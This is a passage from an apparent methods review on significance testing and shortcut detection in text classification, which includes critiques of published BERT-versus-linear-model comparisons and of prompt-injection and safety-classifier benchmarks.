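The usual standard errors can also be too small in tests of language models. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package for such tests, cites work by Miller in which standard errors that account for groups can be more than three times the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a finding by Messing that typical standard errors in language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half what it should be, a difference in F1 appears to be twice as many standard errors from zero as it really is.

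### Overlapping folds

Researchers who use cross-validation often compare two models with a paired t-test on the differences between their scores in each fold. If the k differences have a mean of d and a standard deviation of s, then

t = d / (s × √(1/k))

The formula assumes that the differences are independent. In five-fold cross-validation, each model trains on four of the five parts, so any two training sets share three quarters of their texts. If those texts happen to suit the transformer, they help it in both folds. The folds then resemble each other more than separate experiments would, so the test overstates how certain the result is.

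Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, derive a correction. Suppose each difference has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ. Then

variance of the mean = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

expected value of s² = σ² × (1 − ρ)

Dividing the first by the second gives 1/k + ρ/(1 − ρ), but the ordinary t-test uses only 1/k. The correlation is hard to estimate from the data. Nadeau and Bengio approximate it by assuming that a model's error on a test text depends on the text and the size of the training set, but not on which texts are in it. Under that assumption, ρ/(1 − ρ) equals n_test/n_train, and the corrected statistic is

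t = d / (s × √(1/k + n_test/n_train))

For five folds, the correction replaces 1/5 with 1/5 + 1/4 = 0.45, which multiplies t by √(0.20/0.45) = 2/3. If a transformer leads by 1.0, 3.5, 2.0, 0.5 and 3.0 points in the five folds, its average lead is 2 points. The ordinary test gives t = 3.51 (p = 0.025), and the corrected test gives t = 2.34 (p = 0.079).

Repeating cross-validation with new random folds makes the ordinary test worse, because more repetitions shrink 1/k towards zero without adding any new texts. The correction prevents this because its n_test/n_train term stays the same. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning*, one model leads by an average of 2.5 points across 50 differences from ten-fold splits. The ordinary test gives t = 4.42 (p = 0.00006), while the corrected test gives t = 1.73 (p = 0.09).

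In simulations with small samples from a letter-recognition dataset, the ordinary test found false differences far more often than the intended 10%, while the corrected test's rate stayed close to 10%. But the correction is an approximation designed for repeated random splits. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) shows, for a different kind of statistic, that the correction can overstate the variance in k-fold cross-validation, whereas the ordinary test understates it whenever the folds are positively correlated. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) cites a proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that k-fold cross-validation has no universal unbiased estimate of its variance.

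Cunha and colleagues describe a paired t-test with a correction for multiple comparisons, but they don't mention correcting for overlapping folds, so some of the small gaps they treat as significant may not be.

### Tests across datasets

A broader claim, such as that RoBERTa beats linear models on topic classification in general, needs a test across datasets. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) points out that the sample size is then the number of datasets, however many texts each one has. Demšar advises against averaging scores across datasets or running a t-test on them. A 5-point gap may not mean the same thing on two datasets, and one extreme result can dominate the average, as RoBERTa's failed runs did in the study by Reusens and colleagues.

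To compare two models across several datasets, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test. It ranks the gaps between their scores by size, ignoring which model won, and then adds up the ranks of each model's wins. On the 11 topic datasets of Cunha and colleagues, RoBERTa loses to the best classical model only on WOS-5736, by 1.2 points, and on 20NG, by 3.0. These are the third and seventh smallest gaps, so the classical models' ranks add up to 10. With 11 datasets, the difference is significant at the 5% level if the smaller sum is 10 or less, so RoBERTa's lead is only just significant (p = 0.042). BERT's lead is not significant, because the ranks of its four losses add up to 16.5. Two of the 11 datasets are versions of the same collection of scientific abstracts, which makes the evidence for RoBERTa's lead somewhat weaker than the p-value implies.

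With five datasets, this test cannot reach the 5% level, because even if one model wins on all five, the p-value is 2/2⁵ = 0.0625. The linear SVM's five wins over XGBoost in the survey by Scherp and colleagues are therefore not significant across datasets, although some of the individual gaps are large.

For more than two models, Demšar recommends the Friedman test. Each dataset ranks the K models from 1 to K, and the test compares their average ranks, R₁ to R_K, over N datasets:

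χ² = 12N / (K(K + 1)) × (ΣRⱼ² − K(K + 1)²/4)

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) note that this test doesn't assume normally distributed scores and that outliers have little effect on it. A large χ² means that the models probably don't all perform equally well, but it doesn't identify which ones differ. For that, researchers often use the Nemenyi test, which counts two models as different if their average ranks are further apart than

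critical difference = q × √(K(K + 1)/(6N))

The value of q depends on the number of models. Reusens and colleagues ranked 11 combinations of model and input on 20 datasets, which gives a q of 3.22 and a critical difference of 3.38 places. Logistic regression's lead over XGBoost exceeds the critical difference on TF-IDF features (3.75 places) but not on FastText vectors (0.75 places).

The gap between two models' average ranks depends on which other models are in the table. If RoBERTa beats an SVM by 3 points on a dataset, they are one place apart when no other model scores between them and five places apart when four do. Adding variants of one model can therefore make the difference between two others significant. The Wilcoxon test avoids this problem because it uses only the scores of the two models being compared.

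### Many comparisons

Eleven models form 55 pairs. If all the models were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce nearly three "significant" differences on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so each p-value must be below 0.05/55, or about 0.0009. The Nemenyi test already accounts for the number of pairs.

Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* combines it with the corrected t-test for the six pairs formed by four encoders. With p-values of 0.001, 0.009, 0.02, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6, Bonferroni's method would count only the first difference as significant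 (limit 0.0083). Holm's method would also count the second (limit 0.01) and stop at the third (limit 0.0125).

No correction can account for comparisons that researchers made but did not report. Gundersen and colleagues list causes of false conclusions, including choosing the data or the analysis after seeing which gives a significant result. For example, researchers might try micro-F1, macro-F1 and weighted F1, then report only the one with the lowest p-value.

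### How many texts a test needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Card and colleagues calculate the power of McNemar's test for two models with the rates used above, where only the first model is right on 6% of texts and only the second is right on 4%. The test's power to detect this 2-point difference is about 25% with 500 test texts, about 50% with 1,000 and nearly 80% with 2,000.

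Low power also inflates the differences that turn out significant. With 500 texts, only an unusually large gap passes the test, so significant results would average 1.9 times the true difference of 2 points. If journals publish mainly significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to report leads that are too large.

Power also depends on how often the models agree. If the models differed by the same 2 points but agreed on 97.5% of texts instead of 90%, 500 texts would be enough. A transformer and a word-count model probably agree less often than two transformers do, so detecting the same difference between them takes more texts.

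Card and colleagues also estimated the smallest improvement over the best existing model that each GLUE test set could detect with 80% power:

| Test set | Texts | Smallest detectable improvement (points) | Average improvement in papers claiming a record (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

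The typical improvement claimed on MRPC and SST-2 was too small to confirm with their test sets. BERT's 10-point lead over logistic regression on film-review sentences is clearly more than chance. It is about 11 times the standard error for a test set of 3,554 sentences, even without pairing the two models' predictions on each sentence. Confirming a 1-point lead on a topic dataset would take almost 8,000 test texts if the models disagreed on a tenth of them.

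The uncertainty in an F1 difference depends more on the number of positive texts than on the total number of texts. In the example with 100 positive texts and 60 errors per model, the standard error of the difference is 0.8 points for accuracy and about 4 points for F1. Adding a thousand negative texts that both models label correctly would barely change the F1 difference or its standard error.

### Differences that matter

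A statistically significant difference can be too small to matter. QQP's test set is large enough to detect a difference of a tenth of a point, but few users would accept a much slower model for so small a gain. For a service that labels ten million texts a day, though, that gain would mean 10,000 fewer mistakes each day.

Bouthillier and colleagues propose estimating how often one method would beat the other if researchers repeated the whole experiment with new splits and seeds. They call a result meaningful if this probability could plausibly be 75% or more, and recommend declaring a winner only if the result is both significant and meaningful. If a transformer wins 300 of 500 paired runs, the 95% interval for its chance of winning is about 56% to 64%. This result is significant because the whole interval is above 50%, but it doesn't reach the 75% needed to be meaningful.

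In the simulations, comparing one run of each method and requiring a lead as large as a typical published improvement missed about 75% of the meaningful differences. The proposed rule, which uses the probability that one method beats the other, missed about 30%, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. But this probability doesn't measure the size of the lead, so a model that is 0.1 points better on every split wins 100% of the time.

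### Showing that the simple model is as good

Tests often find no significant difference because they are too weak to detect one. Such a result doesn't establish, for example, that the BiLSTM and logistic regression in the study by Reusens and colleagues are equally good. An interval is easier to interpret. Khan and Misri report an interval of −1.5 to 3.4 points for their encoder's final lead over logistic regression, so the two might be equal, but the encoder might also be 3 points better.

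To support a claim that the simple model is as good, researchers first choose a margin, the largest deficit they would consider unimportant. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero, the models are equivalent at the 5% level. If the only concern is whether the simple model is worse, researchers can use a non-inferiority test, in which its deficit only has to stay below the margin. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* uses this approach to test whether a panel of 50 blood markers is nearly as good as one of 1,000.

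Suppose B, the model that was alone right on 4% of texts, is logistic regression, A is a transformer, and the margin is 3 points of accuracy:

| Test texts | Logistic regression's deficit, 90% interval | Significantly worse (McNemar, 5%)? | Within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 5,000 | 1.3 to 2.7 | Yes | Yes |

A test set of 1,000 texts is too small to show either that logistic regression is worse or that the difference is smaller than the researchers said they cared about. A set of 5,000 is large enough to show both. The same method works for F1, using an interval from a paired bootstrap.

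Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does with its equivalence bounds. Otherwise they could see the 3.6 in the first row and choose a margin of 4 points to fit it. A strict margin also requires a lot of test data. If two models are equally accurate and disagree on 10% of texts, researchers need about 6,200 test texts for an 80% chance of showing that the simple one is less than a point worse.

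## Does a higher F1 show that the model learned the intended distinction?

A significance test can show that a transformer would probably keep its lead on more texts from the same source, but not what the model bases its answers on. A classifier of film reviews should respond to the reviewers' opinions, but it can also score well by responding to something that merely accompanied those opinions in the collected reviews.

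### Shortcuts and leaked labels

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but isn't what the label describes. Suppose researchers take most of their positive reviews from a fan magazine that ends each review with ticket prices, and most of their negative ones from a newspaper that doesn't. The word "tickets" then occurs in 90% of the positive reviews and 5% of the negative ones. A rule that labels a review positive whenever it contains "tickets" doesn't use the reviewer's opinion. But on a test set with 100 reviews of each kind, it has 90 true positives, 5 false positives and 10 false negatives, for an F1 of 180/195 = 0.92.

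A held-out test set from the same collection can't expose this rule, because a random split gives the training and test sets the same mix of sources. A larger test set or more cross-validation folds wouldn't help. On reviews from a third publication, where "tickets" occurs in 10% of each kind, the rule's F1 falls to 20/120 = 0.17.

Label leakage means that the input contains information that gives away the label but would be absent in real use, such as a security marking left in the text of a diplomatic cable. The word "tickets" differs from a leaked marking because it will still appear in new reviews, though it will help little in classifying them.

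Test texts can also end up in the training set. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) trained a Polish classifier for harmful text on a mixture of public collections. They compared the training texts with the public benchmarks they planned to use and found that 899 of the 900 texts in one benchmark were also in the training set. They excluded that benchmark, but without the check they would have reported an F1 of 0.997 on texts the model had already seen. Their search ignored capitalization and spacing but otherwise required an exact match, so it could have missed near-copies.

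### Checking the data with word counts

A linear baseline can reveal many shortcuts because people can read its weights. If researchers sort the vocabulary by weight, "tickets" will be near the top for "positive", where it looks out of place. The method works less well when a shortcut is spread over many words. If the magazine ended every review with the same ten-word sentence, the penalty on large weights would divide the weight among those words, and perhaps none would stand out.

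If logistic regression has an F1 of 0.97 and a transformer 0.98, vocabulary is enough to solve nearly the whole test. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used fake-news dataset, relies on linear models partly because a near-perfect score from such a limited model would mean that high scores on that dataset can't be credited to sophisticated inference.

Even a model that ignores the words can do well. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) trains logistic regression to separate human from machine-written text using 27 features such as sentence length, punctuation and line breaks. On three sets of scientific texts, four features alone gave an AUC of 0.943 to 0.997. (AUC is the probability that a random text from one class gets a higher score than a random text from the other, so 0.5 is guessing.)

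On two collections of abstracts, formatting was almost useless, with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.55, but TF-IDF reached at least 0.99 because of a difference in average word length. The paper treats formatting left over from data collection as spurious and differences in style as legitimate. The scores alone can't separate these two cases, so someone has to know how the dataset was made.

### Models that saw half of each question

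The best-known discovery of this kind involved natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Without the premise, a model should do little better than guessing, which is right about 33% of the time. In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right about 67% of the time on SNLI, then the standard dataset, and about 53% on its successor, MultiNLI. Poliak and colleagues reported similar results the same year.

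The cause was how people wrote the data. Paid workers read a premise and wrote a hypothesis for each label, often using a negative word such as "nobody" or "never" for a contradiction. When Gururangan and colleagues kept only the test items that their half-input model got wrong, the leading models of the time scored much lower.

Half-input models can't find every shortcut, because some require both sentences. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues wrote items to test one of these, the assumption that a premise implies any hypothesis built from its words. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer thanked the judge". BERT was 84% accurate on MultiNLI, but it got fewer than one in five of McCoy's items right when this assumption gave the wrong answer. A low score from a half-input model or any other weak baseline therefore doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts.

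### When the category is a matter of vocabulary

A high score from a linear model doesn't prove that a dataset is flawed, because some labels depend mostly on vocabulary. For example, a model that uses the word "wheat" to recognise articles about wheat prices is using the right evidence.

How much vocabulary explains varies widely among safety classifiers, which screen messages to and from language models. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, compared models on four kinds of data. The SVM and boosting used TF-IDF features plus eight simple measurements such as text length, while DeBERTa (an encoder) and Gemma (a language model with 2 billion weights) were fine-tuned. The table gives F1 for the positive class. The first column of scores follows from the class sizes:

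| Data | Everything labelled positive | Linear SVM | Gradient boosting | DeBERTa | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | 0.71 | 0.964 | 0.968 | 0.963 | 0.974 |
| Hate speech | 0.67 | 0.838 | 0.872 | 0.889 | 0.915 |
| Toxic text | 0.15 | 0.603 | not comparable | 0.598 | 0.600 |
| Personal data | 0.94 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

For personal data, 100 TF-IDF columns were enough for an F1 of 0.988. This score could be legitimate, since words such as "phone" often precede a phone number, or the texts could follow a few templates. Context can help more with hate speech, because the same word can be an insult in one message and a quotation in another, and there Gemma leads the SVM by almost 8 points. Boosting also beats the SVM on hate speech, although the SVM usually does better on word counts. The training set had 549,438 texts, probably enough for a tree to find many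 examples of even fairly rare words.

The SVM and Gemma have nearly the same F1 on toxic text, but they make different mistakes. The SVM missed half of the toxic texts (precision 0.77, recall 0.50), while more than half of the texts Gemma flagged were not toxic (precision 0.44, recall 0.93). Their similar F1 scores therefore don't show that they use the same evidence. A higher decision threshold might raise Gemma's F1 above the SVM's.

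*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses logistic regression on TF-IDF to check whether a language model's internal activations carry information beyond vocabulary. They did for sentiment, where the activations gave an AUC of 0.97 and TF-IDF gave 0.83, a gap the paper attributes to negation and sarcasm. For toxicity, TF-IDF reached 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled texts but only 0.836 with 500. A low linear score can therefore result from having too few labels rather than from a category that depends on word order.

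### When the transformer uses shortcuts too

A transformer can use any shortcut available to a word-count model, as well as others that depend on word order or combinations of words. Its lead over a linear baseline could come from learning the intended distinction better, from these subtler shortcuts, or from both.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text meant to override a language model's instructions. Besides an ordinary test set, they used harmless prompts on subjects such as security and prompt design. They took 872 of these from public collections and wrote 600 themselves. The last three columns give the percentage of harmless prompts that each model wrongly flagged at a threshold of 0.5:

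| Model | F1, ordinary test | Ordinary prompts | Security-related, public | Security-related, written for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on TF-IDF | 0.966 | 5.1 | 46.2 | 33.2 |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5 | 46.1 | 48.4 |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 1.2 | 31.4 | 48.1 |

The encoders have a higher F1 and raise fewer false alarms on ordinary prompts. But DistilBERT is no better than the linear model on public security-related prompts, and both encoders are worse than the linear model on the security-related prompts written for the test.

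The linear model's weights help explain its false alarms. "Tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system" have weights above 5 towards "injection". Of the 872 harmless public prompts, 342 also contain words that refer to systems, tools or context. The model gave an injection probability of 0.85 to one request for help writing a system prompt for a legal research tool.

The largest weights belong to "and", "the" and "you", which Shire and Kim set aside as generic. These weights may be more worrying, because the attacks and the harmless prompts mostly came from different collections. Heavy weights on such common words could mean that the model partly learned to tell the collections apart.

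There is no such list of words for the encoders. Their false alarms occur on the same kind of prompt, and in one run DeBERTa gave 32% of the harmless security-related prompts an injection probability of at least 0.9. Shire and Kim consider it plausible that the encoders rely on similar associations, but say they haven't shown this.

They also retrained both encoders with 419 additional harmless prompts about security. DeBERTa's false-alarm rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts written for the test, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. It had apparently learned to recognise one style of harmless prompt rather than harmless prompts in general. Its F1 on the ordinary test was 0.988 before retraining and 0.989 after, so that score did not reveal the problem or the partial repair.

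### Texts from another source or period

An out-of-distribution test uses texts from a different source or period than the training texts, so shortcuts tied to the original source should stop working. Górski and colleagues tested Baszta, a fine-tuned encoder with 124 million weights, on 520 prompts from an outside collection. Their baseline was logistic regression on TF-IDF features of words and character sequences. The table gives macro-F1 over five categories of harm:

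| | Familiar texts | Outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.868 | 0.462 |
| Baszta | 0.911 | 0.496 |
| Baszta's lead (points) | 4.3 | 3.4 |

Both models lose about 41 points, and Baszta's lead doesn't grow. Górski and colleagues conclude that classifying familiar texts depends mostly on vocabulary and that the transformer is mainly useful for unfamiliar ones. A 3.4-point lead is weak support for the second conclusion. Only four of the 520 prompts are vulgar, yet that category makes up a fifth of macro-F1. The researchers also used this test to choose among versions of Baszta, an advantage logistic regression didn't have.

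Baszta has a clearer lead on micro-F1, 0.778 to 0.642, but this measure is even less informative. The label "crime" applies to 505 of the prompts. On the part of the test where the researchers tried it, a model that always answers "crime" has a micro-F1 of 0.910 and a macro-F1 of 0.197.

F1 may fall on outside texts because the decision thresholds no longer fit, rather than because the model learned shortcuts. When Górski and colleagues readjusted Baszta's probabilities and thresholds on a third of the outside prompts, its macro-F1 on the rest rose from 0.493 to 0.699. The model had ranked many of the prompts correctly but given them probabilities that were too low. However, the outside collection contains almost no safe text, and the new settings were useless in practice because Baszta labelled every safe text as "crime".

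Scores on familiar texts also didn't identify the version that did best on the outside test. Three versions of Baszta ranked in opposite orders on familiar texts (macro-F1 of 0.9111, 0.9136 and 0.9138) and on the outside test (0.699, 0.656 and 0.606). The differences on familiar texts are small enough to be chance, but anyone choosing by them would have picked the version with the lowest outside score.

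Researchers with texts from several sources can train on some sources and test on the rest. Majhi and colleagues trained models on four collections of jailbreak prompts and tested them on five others. The best SVM had an F1 of 0.424, DeBERTa 0.645 and Gemma 0.795. But 97% of the test prompts were attacks, so a classifier that always answered "unsafe" would have an F1 of 0.985, higher than any of the eight models they compared.

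Some of Gemma's advantage came from flagging more prompts overall, including harmless ones. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged just over 20 of the 100 harmless prompts, compared with about 7 for the SVM. Gemma leads the SVM by 37 points in F1 but by only about 12 points in balanced accuracy (roughly 0.72 compared with 0.60).

Gemma scored 0.997 on the same five collections after training on a random mixture of all nine, 20 points higher than when it had not trained on those five. Unless the researchers removed the overlap, about 70% of the test prompts were also in that training mixture.

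Outside tests can have shortcuts of their own. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on one familiar and three outside sets. The table gives macro-F1, averaged over three versions of the training data:

| Test | Logistic regression on TF-IDF | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar prompts | 0.595 | 0.954 | 0.935 |
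| Harmful requests and everyday instructions | 0.496 | 0.748 | 0.753 |
| Injections and harmless lookalikes | 0.808 | 0.636 | 0.731 |
| Injections and ordinary prompts | 0.673 | 0.643 | 0.637 |

The encoders are far ahead on the first two tests. Pretraining should help a great deal with so few training prompts, but the gap on familiar prompts is probably too wide for pretraining alone to explain. Logistic regression had an accuracy of only 60% on those prompts, and always answering "attack" would give 73%. Its AUC was 0.90, however, so its threshold was evidently poor.

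The linear model scores higher on the lookalikes than it did on familiar prompts, and it beats both encoders there. Akinrele and Gowda attribute this to telltale words in that dataset. The attacks come from one collection and the harmless prompts from another, so words that the model had learned to associate with attacks may be common in the attack collection and rare in the harmless one. A linear baseline is therefore as useful for checking an outside test as for checking the original one.

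Splitting by date also helps keep related texts, such as posts from the same newsgroup discussion, from appearing in both the training and test sets, as they would in a random split. That overlap probably favours a word-count model, because names and signatures repeat across the posts. A date split won't remove a shortcut that persists over time, such as ticket prices that a magazine regularly prints.

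### Small edits and missing words

In another test, an editor changes as few words of a text as possible to flip its correct label, and the model has to classify both versions correctly. Suppose a logistic regression gives "dull" a weight of −2, "gripping" +1 and "horror" −1.5. The weight for "horror" is negative because most horror films in the training set had bad reviews. "A dull horror film" gets z = −3.5. Changing "dull" to "gripping" raises z only to −0.5, so the model still predicts "negative" because it treats the genre as evidence of a negative review.

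In 2020, Kaushik and colleagues had people edit IMDb film reviews in this way. They trained models on about 1,700 original reviews and tested them on both versions. Accuracy was lower on the edited reviews, falling from about 80% to 51% for a linear SVM and from 87% to 82% for BERT. BERT therefore responded much better than the SVM to the words that carried the opinion, by more than its 7-point lead on the original reviews suggested. Such edits can also improve training. As Shire and Kim recount, Wang and Culotta added examples with flipped labels to the training data, and their classifiers stayed accurate on shifted data where an ordinary one got much worse.

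Researchers can also remove suspect words and score the model again. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* removes the words with the largest weights in the linear model. If removing 20 words sharply lowers that model's F1, the model relied mostly on those words. If F1 barely changes, the model uses evidence from many words, which could reflect a real difference in content or a difference in style between two sources.

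The same test is harder to interpret for a transformer. The removed words come from the linear model's list, so the transformer may not rely on them. Texts with gaps are also unlike the sentences it was pretrained on. Removing the same number of random words from the same texts shows how much of the fall in F1 is due to the gaps. For either model, someone still has to judge whether the removed words were shortcuts. For example, deleting "dull" from film reviews would also lower F1, but "dull" is not a shortcut because it expresses the reviewer's opinion.

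## What do two published claims of superiority establish?

Two recent papers report that a fine-tuned BERT beats logistic regression and other simple models. One compares the models on 16,000 diplomatic cables and finds that BERT leads by about 2.4 points. The other tests them on 318 sentences, and nearly every model scores close to perfect. Both papers give enough detail for a reader to recalculate the main results.

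### Sensitive cables

In *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026) trained six models to predict whether US officials had restricted access to a cable. The cables come from a WikiLeaks collection and have the officials' own labels, such as "Unclassified", "Confidential" and "Secret". The researchers merged seven of these labels into two classes, with 8,387 sensitive cables and 7,613 non-sensitive ones, and scored each model by five-fold cross-validation.

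Many raw cables contain text that reveals their label, such as "(S)" for secret at the start of a paragraph or a sentence stating that the cable is classified. Zainab and colleagues deleted these markers, along with standard notices about distribution. Logistic regression had an F1 of 99.0 on the raw collection and 86.8 on the cleaned one. The markers probably account for most of this drop, but perhaps not all of it, because the two sets may not contain the same cables. Without the cleaning, all six models could have scored close to 99, which would have made the comparison nearly useless.

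Some markers may remain in the text Zainab and colleagues used. When Sariçiçek and Dener (2026) cleaned another set of WikiLeaks cables for *SACHN-DeBERTa-v3-Large*, they also removed lines beginning "Classified by" and codes for the legal reason for classification, such as "1.4(b)". Zainab and colleagues don't list either among their removals. They found only ordinary English among the 15 most important words for each class, but a lower-ranked marker could still help a model.

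The baselines were strong. Zainab and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings for logistic regression and the linear SVM, but describe no such search for the transformers. The table gives their scores in percent. The last two columns are approximate counts calculated from recall, precision and the class sizes:

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Recall, sensitive | Precision, sensitive | Sensitive cables missed | False alarms |
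|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 89.14 | 89.33 | 86.66 | 92.21 | 1,119 | 614 |
| ELECTRA | 88.57 | 88.90 | 87.24 | 90.70 | 1,070 | 750 |
| Linear SVM | 86.35 | 86.95 | 86.74 | 87.16 | 1,112 | 1,072 |
| Logistic regression | 86.26 | 86.83 | 86.41 | 87.25 | 1,140 | 1,059 |
| RoBERTa | 85.85 | 86.51 | 86.57 | 86.45 | 1,126 | 1,138 |
| Naive Bayes | 83.91 | 84.92 | 86.40 | 83.48 | 1,141 | 1,434 |

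ELECTRA is an encoder of the same general type as BERT, pretrained to spot words that another network has replaced.

Zainab and colleagues call their F1 "weighted", meaning averaged by class size, but the scores match the F1 of the sensitive class alone. For the SVM, the harmonic mean of precision and recall is

2 × 0.8716 × 0.8674 / (0.8716 + 0.8674) = 0.8695

This is exactly the F1 in the table, whereas the weighted F1 would be about 0.864. The other five models fit the same pattern. The mistake slightly understates BERT's lead over the SVM, which would be about 2.8 points on weighted F1.

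### Two different scores for BERT

A larger problem is that the significance tests don't match the results table. For BERT's lead over the SVM, Zainab and colleagues report a 95% interval of 3.55 to 5.14 points, which excludes the 2.38 points in their own table. The midpoint of each interval is the average gap that went into the test, so readers can compare the two for every pair:

| Comparison | Gap in the results table | Average gap in the test | F1 that the test implies for BERT |
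|---|---|---|---|
| BERT over SVM | 2.38 | 4.35 | 91.3 |
| BERT over logistic regression | 2.50 | 4.47 | 91.3 |
| BERT over Naive Bayes | 4.41 | 6.38 | 91.3 |
| BERT over ELECTRA | 0.43 | 2.40 | 91.3 |
| ELECTRA over SVM | 1.95 | 1.95 | – |

All four tests that involve BERT imply an F1 of 91.3 for it instead of the 89.33 in the table, and the one test without BERT agrees with the table. The most likely explanation is that the tests used scores from a different BERT run.

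A follow-up paper, *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khan and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the lower score is the right one. It compared a new system with BERT on the same 16,000 cables. The two disagreed on 1,042 cables; the new system was right on 643 and BERT on 399. These counts give the new system a 1.5-point lead in accuracy, close to the 1.6 points between its 90.72% and BERT's 89.14%. If BERT had scored 91.3, the new system, with an F1 of 91.23, would have no lead. The follow-up corrects the gap between BERT and Naive Bayes to 4.41 points, but it still cites the original test of BERT against the SVM.

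Even with the lower score, BERT's lead over the SVM is too large to be explained by chance in which cables were in the test folds. BERT made about 446 fewer errors. In the least favourable case for BERT, the two models never misclassified the same cable, so exactly one of them would be wrong on 3,922 cables. The lead would then be 446/√3,922 = 7.1 standard errors, and any overlap in their errors would increase that figure.

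ELECTRA's lead over the SVM is less secure. Correcting for overlapping folds, which *Time for a change* (2016) describes as common practice, reduces the reported t from 4.38 (p = 0.012) to 2.92 (p = 0.043) and widens the interval for the lead from 0.71–3.18 points to 0.09–3.80. ELECTRA is probably better than the SVM on these cables, but its lead could be negligible. In the follow-up, Zainab and colleagues acknowledge that tests on folds can overstate significance and rely mainly on McNemar's test instead.

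### Missed cables and false alarms

Zainab and colleagues consider recall on sensitive cables the most important measure for security, because a missed cable may circulate without access controls. BERT does not lead on that measure, since it missed about seven more sensitive cables than the SVM. Its higher F1 comes entirely from raising about 458 fewer false alarms.

Recall alone is too narrow a criterion, though. BERT's errors do less total harm than the SVM's unless each missed cable is more than about 60 times as harmful as a false alarm.

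The follow-up has better evidence for BERT. Zainab and colleagues retrained it with a loss that counted mistakes on sensitive cables 1.6 times as heavily. Recall rose to 90.27% and precision fell to 88.98%, both still higher than the SVM's. This version missed about 816 sensitive cables and raised about 938 false alarms, fewer of each than the SVM. The SVM could also be retrained to miss fewer sensitive cables, but it would then normally raise more false alarms.

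Merging the labels also means that a missed "Secret" cable counts the same as a missed "Limited Official Use" one, though the difference might matter to users. Gelbard and Hamilton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, kept the levels separate in a set of declassified US documents. Traditional models had about the same overall accuracy as transformers but found fewer of the rare "Top Secret" documents. The cable study can't show whether BERT has a similar advantage.

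The labels also limit what any model can achieve. Two years before BERT appeared, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (Souza, Coelho and colleagues, 2016) studied nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s. Its models found 90% of the classified cables and wrongly flagged fewer than 11% of the others. The paper also called for studies of how consistently officials apply the labels. If officials often disagree, some of BERT's roughly 1,700 errors may be cables that another official would have labelled differently.

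### One transformer or the whole family?

Zainab and colleagues describe a clear gap between transformers and classical models and write that every comparison between the two groups is significant. But RoBERTa scores below both the SVM and logistic regression, and they report no test for it. The follow-up reports that RoBERTa is slightly below the best classical models.

RoBERTa usually does at least as well as BERT, so its low score here may reflect poor settings. Zainab and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so the score could also come from an unlucky run. That seems less likely because RoBERTa's F1 was nearly the same, 86.44, when they retrained it with the weighted loss. In the follow-up, they suggest that RoBERTa's pretraining suits diplomatic language less well. A search over learning rates would help separate these explanations.

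The transformers also processed only the first 256 tokens of each cable. The median sensitive cable has 276 words, so at least half of the sensitive cables were cut short, while the classical models counted every word. Truncation probably had little effect on BERT. In the follow-up, a system that combined BERT and RoBERTa was 90.1% accurate on the first 256 tokens. A fuller version that also compared two parts of the text reached 90.3% on the first 512 tokens and 90.7% on the first and last 256.

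Length may have helped BERT in another way. The median non-sensitive cable has only 64 words, so length alone is quite informative about the label. BERT can detect where a short text ends, whereas TF-IDF features usually lose most of this information when the software rescales each text to the same total size. Zainab and colleagues tested a baseline that used only length and report, without giving its score, that it was much less accurate than the other models. Even a low score wouldn't rule out that length contributes to BERT's lead. Adding word count as a column for logistic regression would test this in a few minutes.

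The original paper therefore supports, at most, the claim that one model, a fine-tuned BERT, had an F1 about 2.4 points higher than a tuned linear SVM on 16,000 cables from one archive. BERT scored higher because it raised fewer false alarms, but it missed about as many sensitive cables as the SVM.

### Sentences about AI in bank reports

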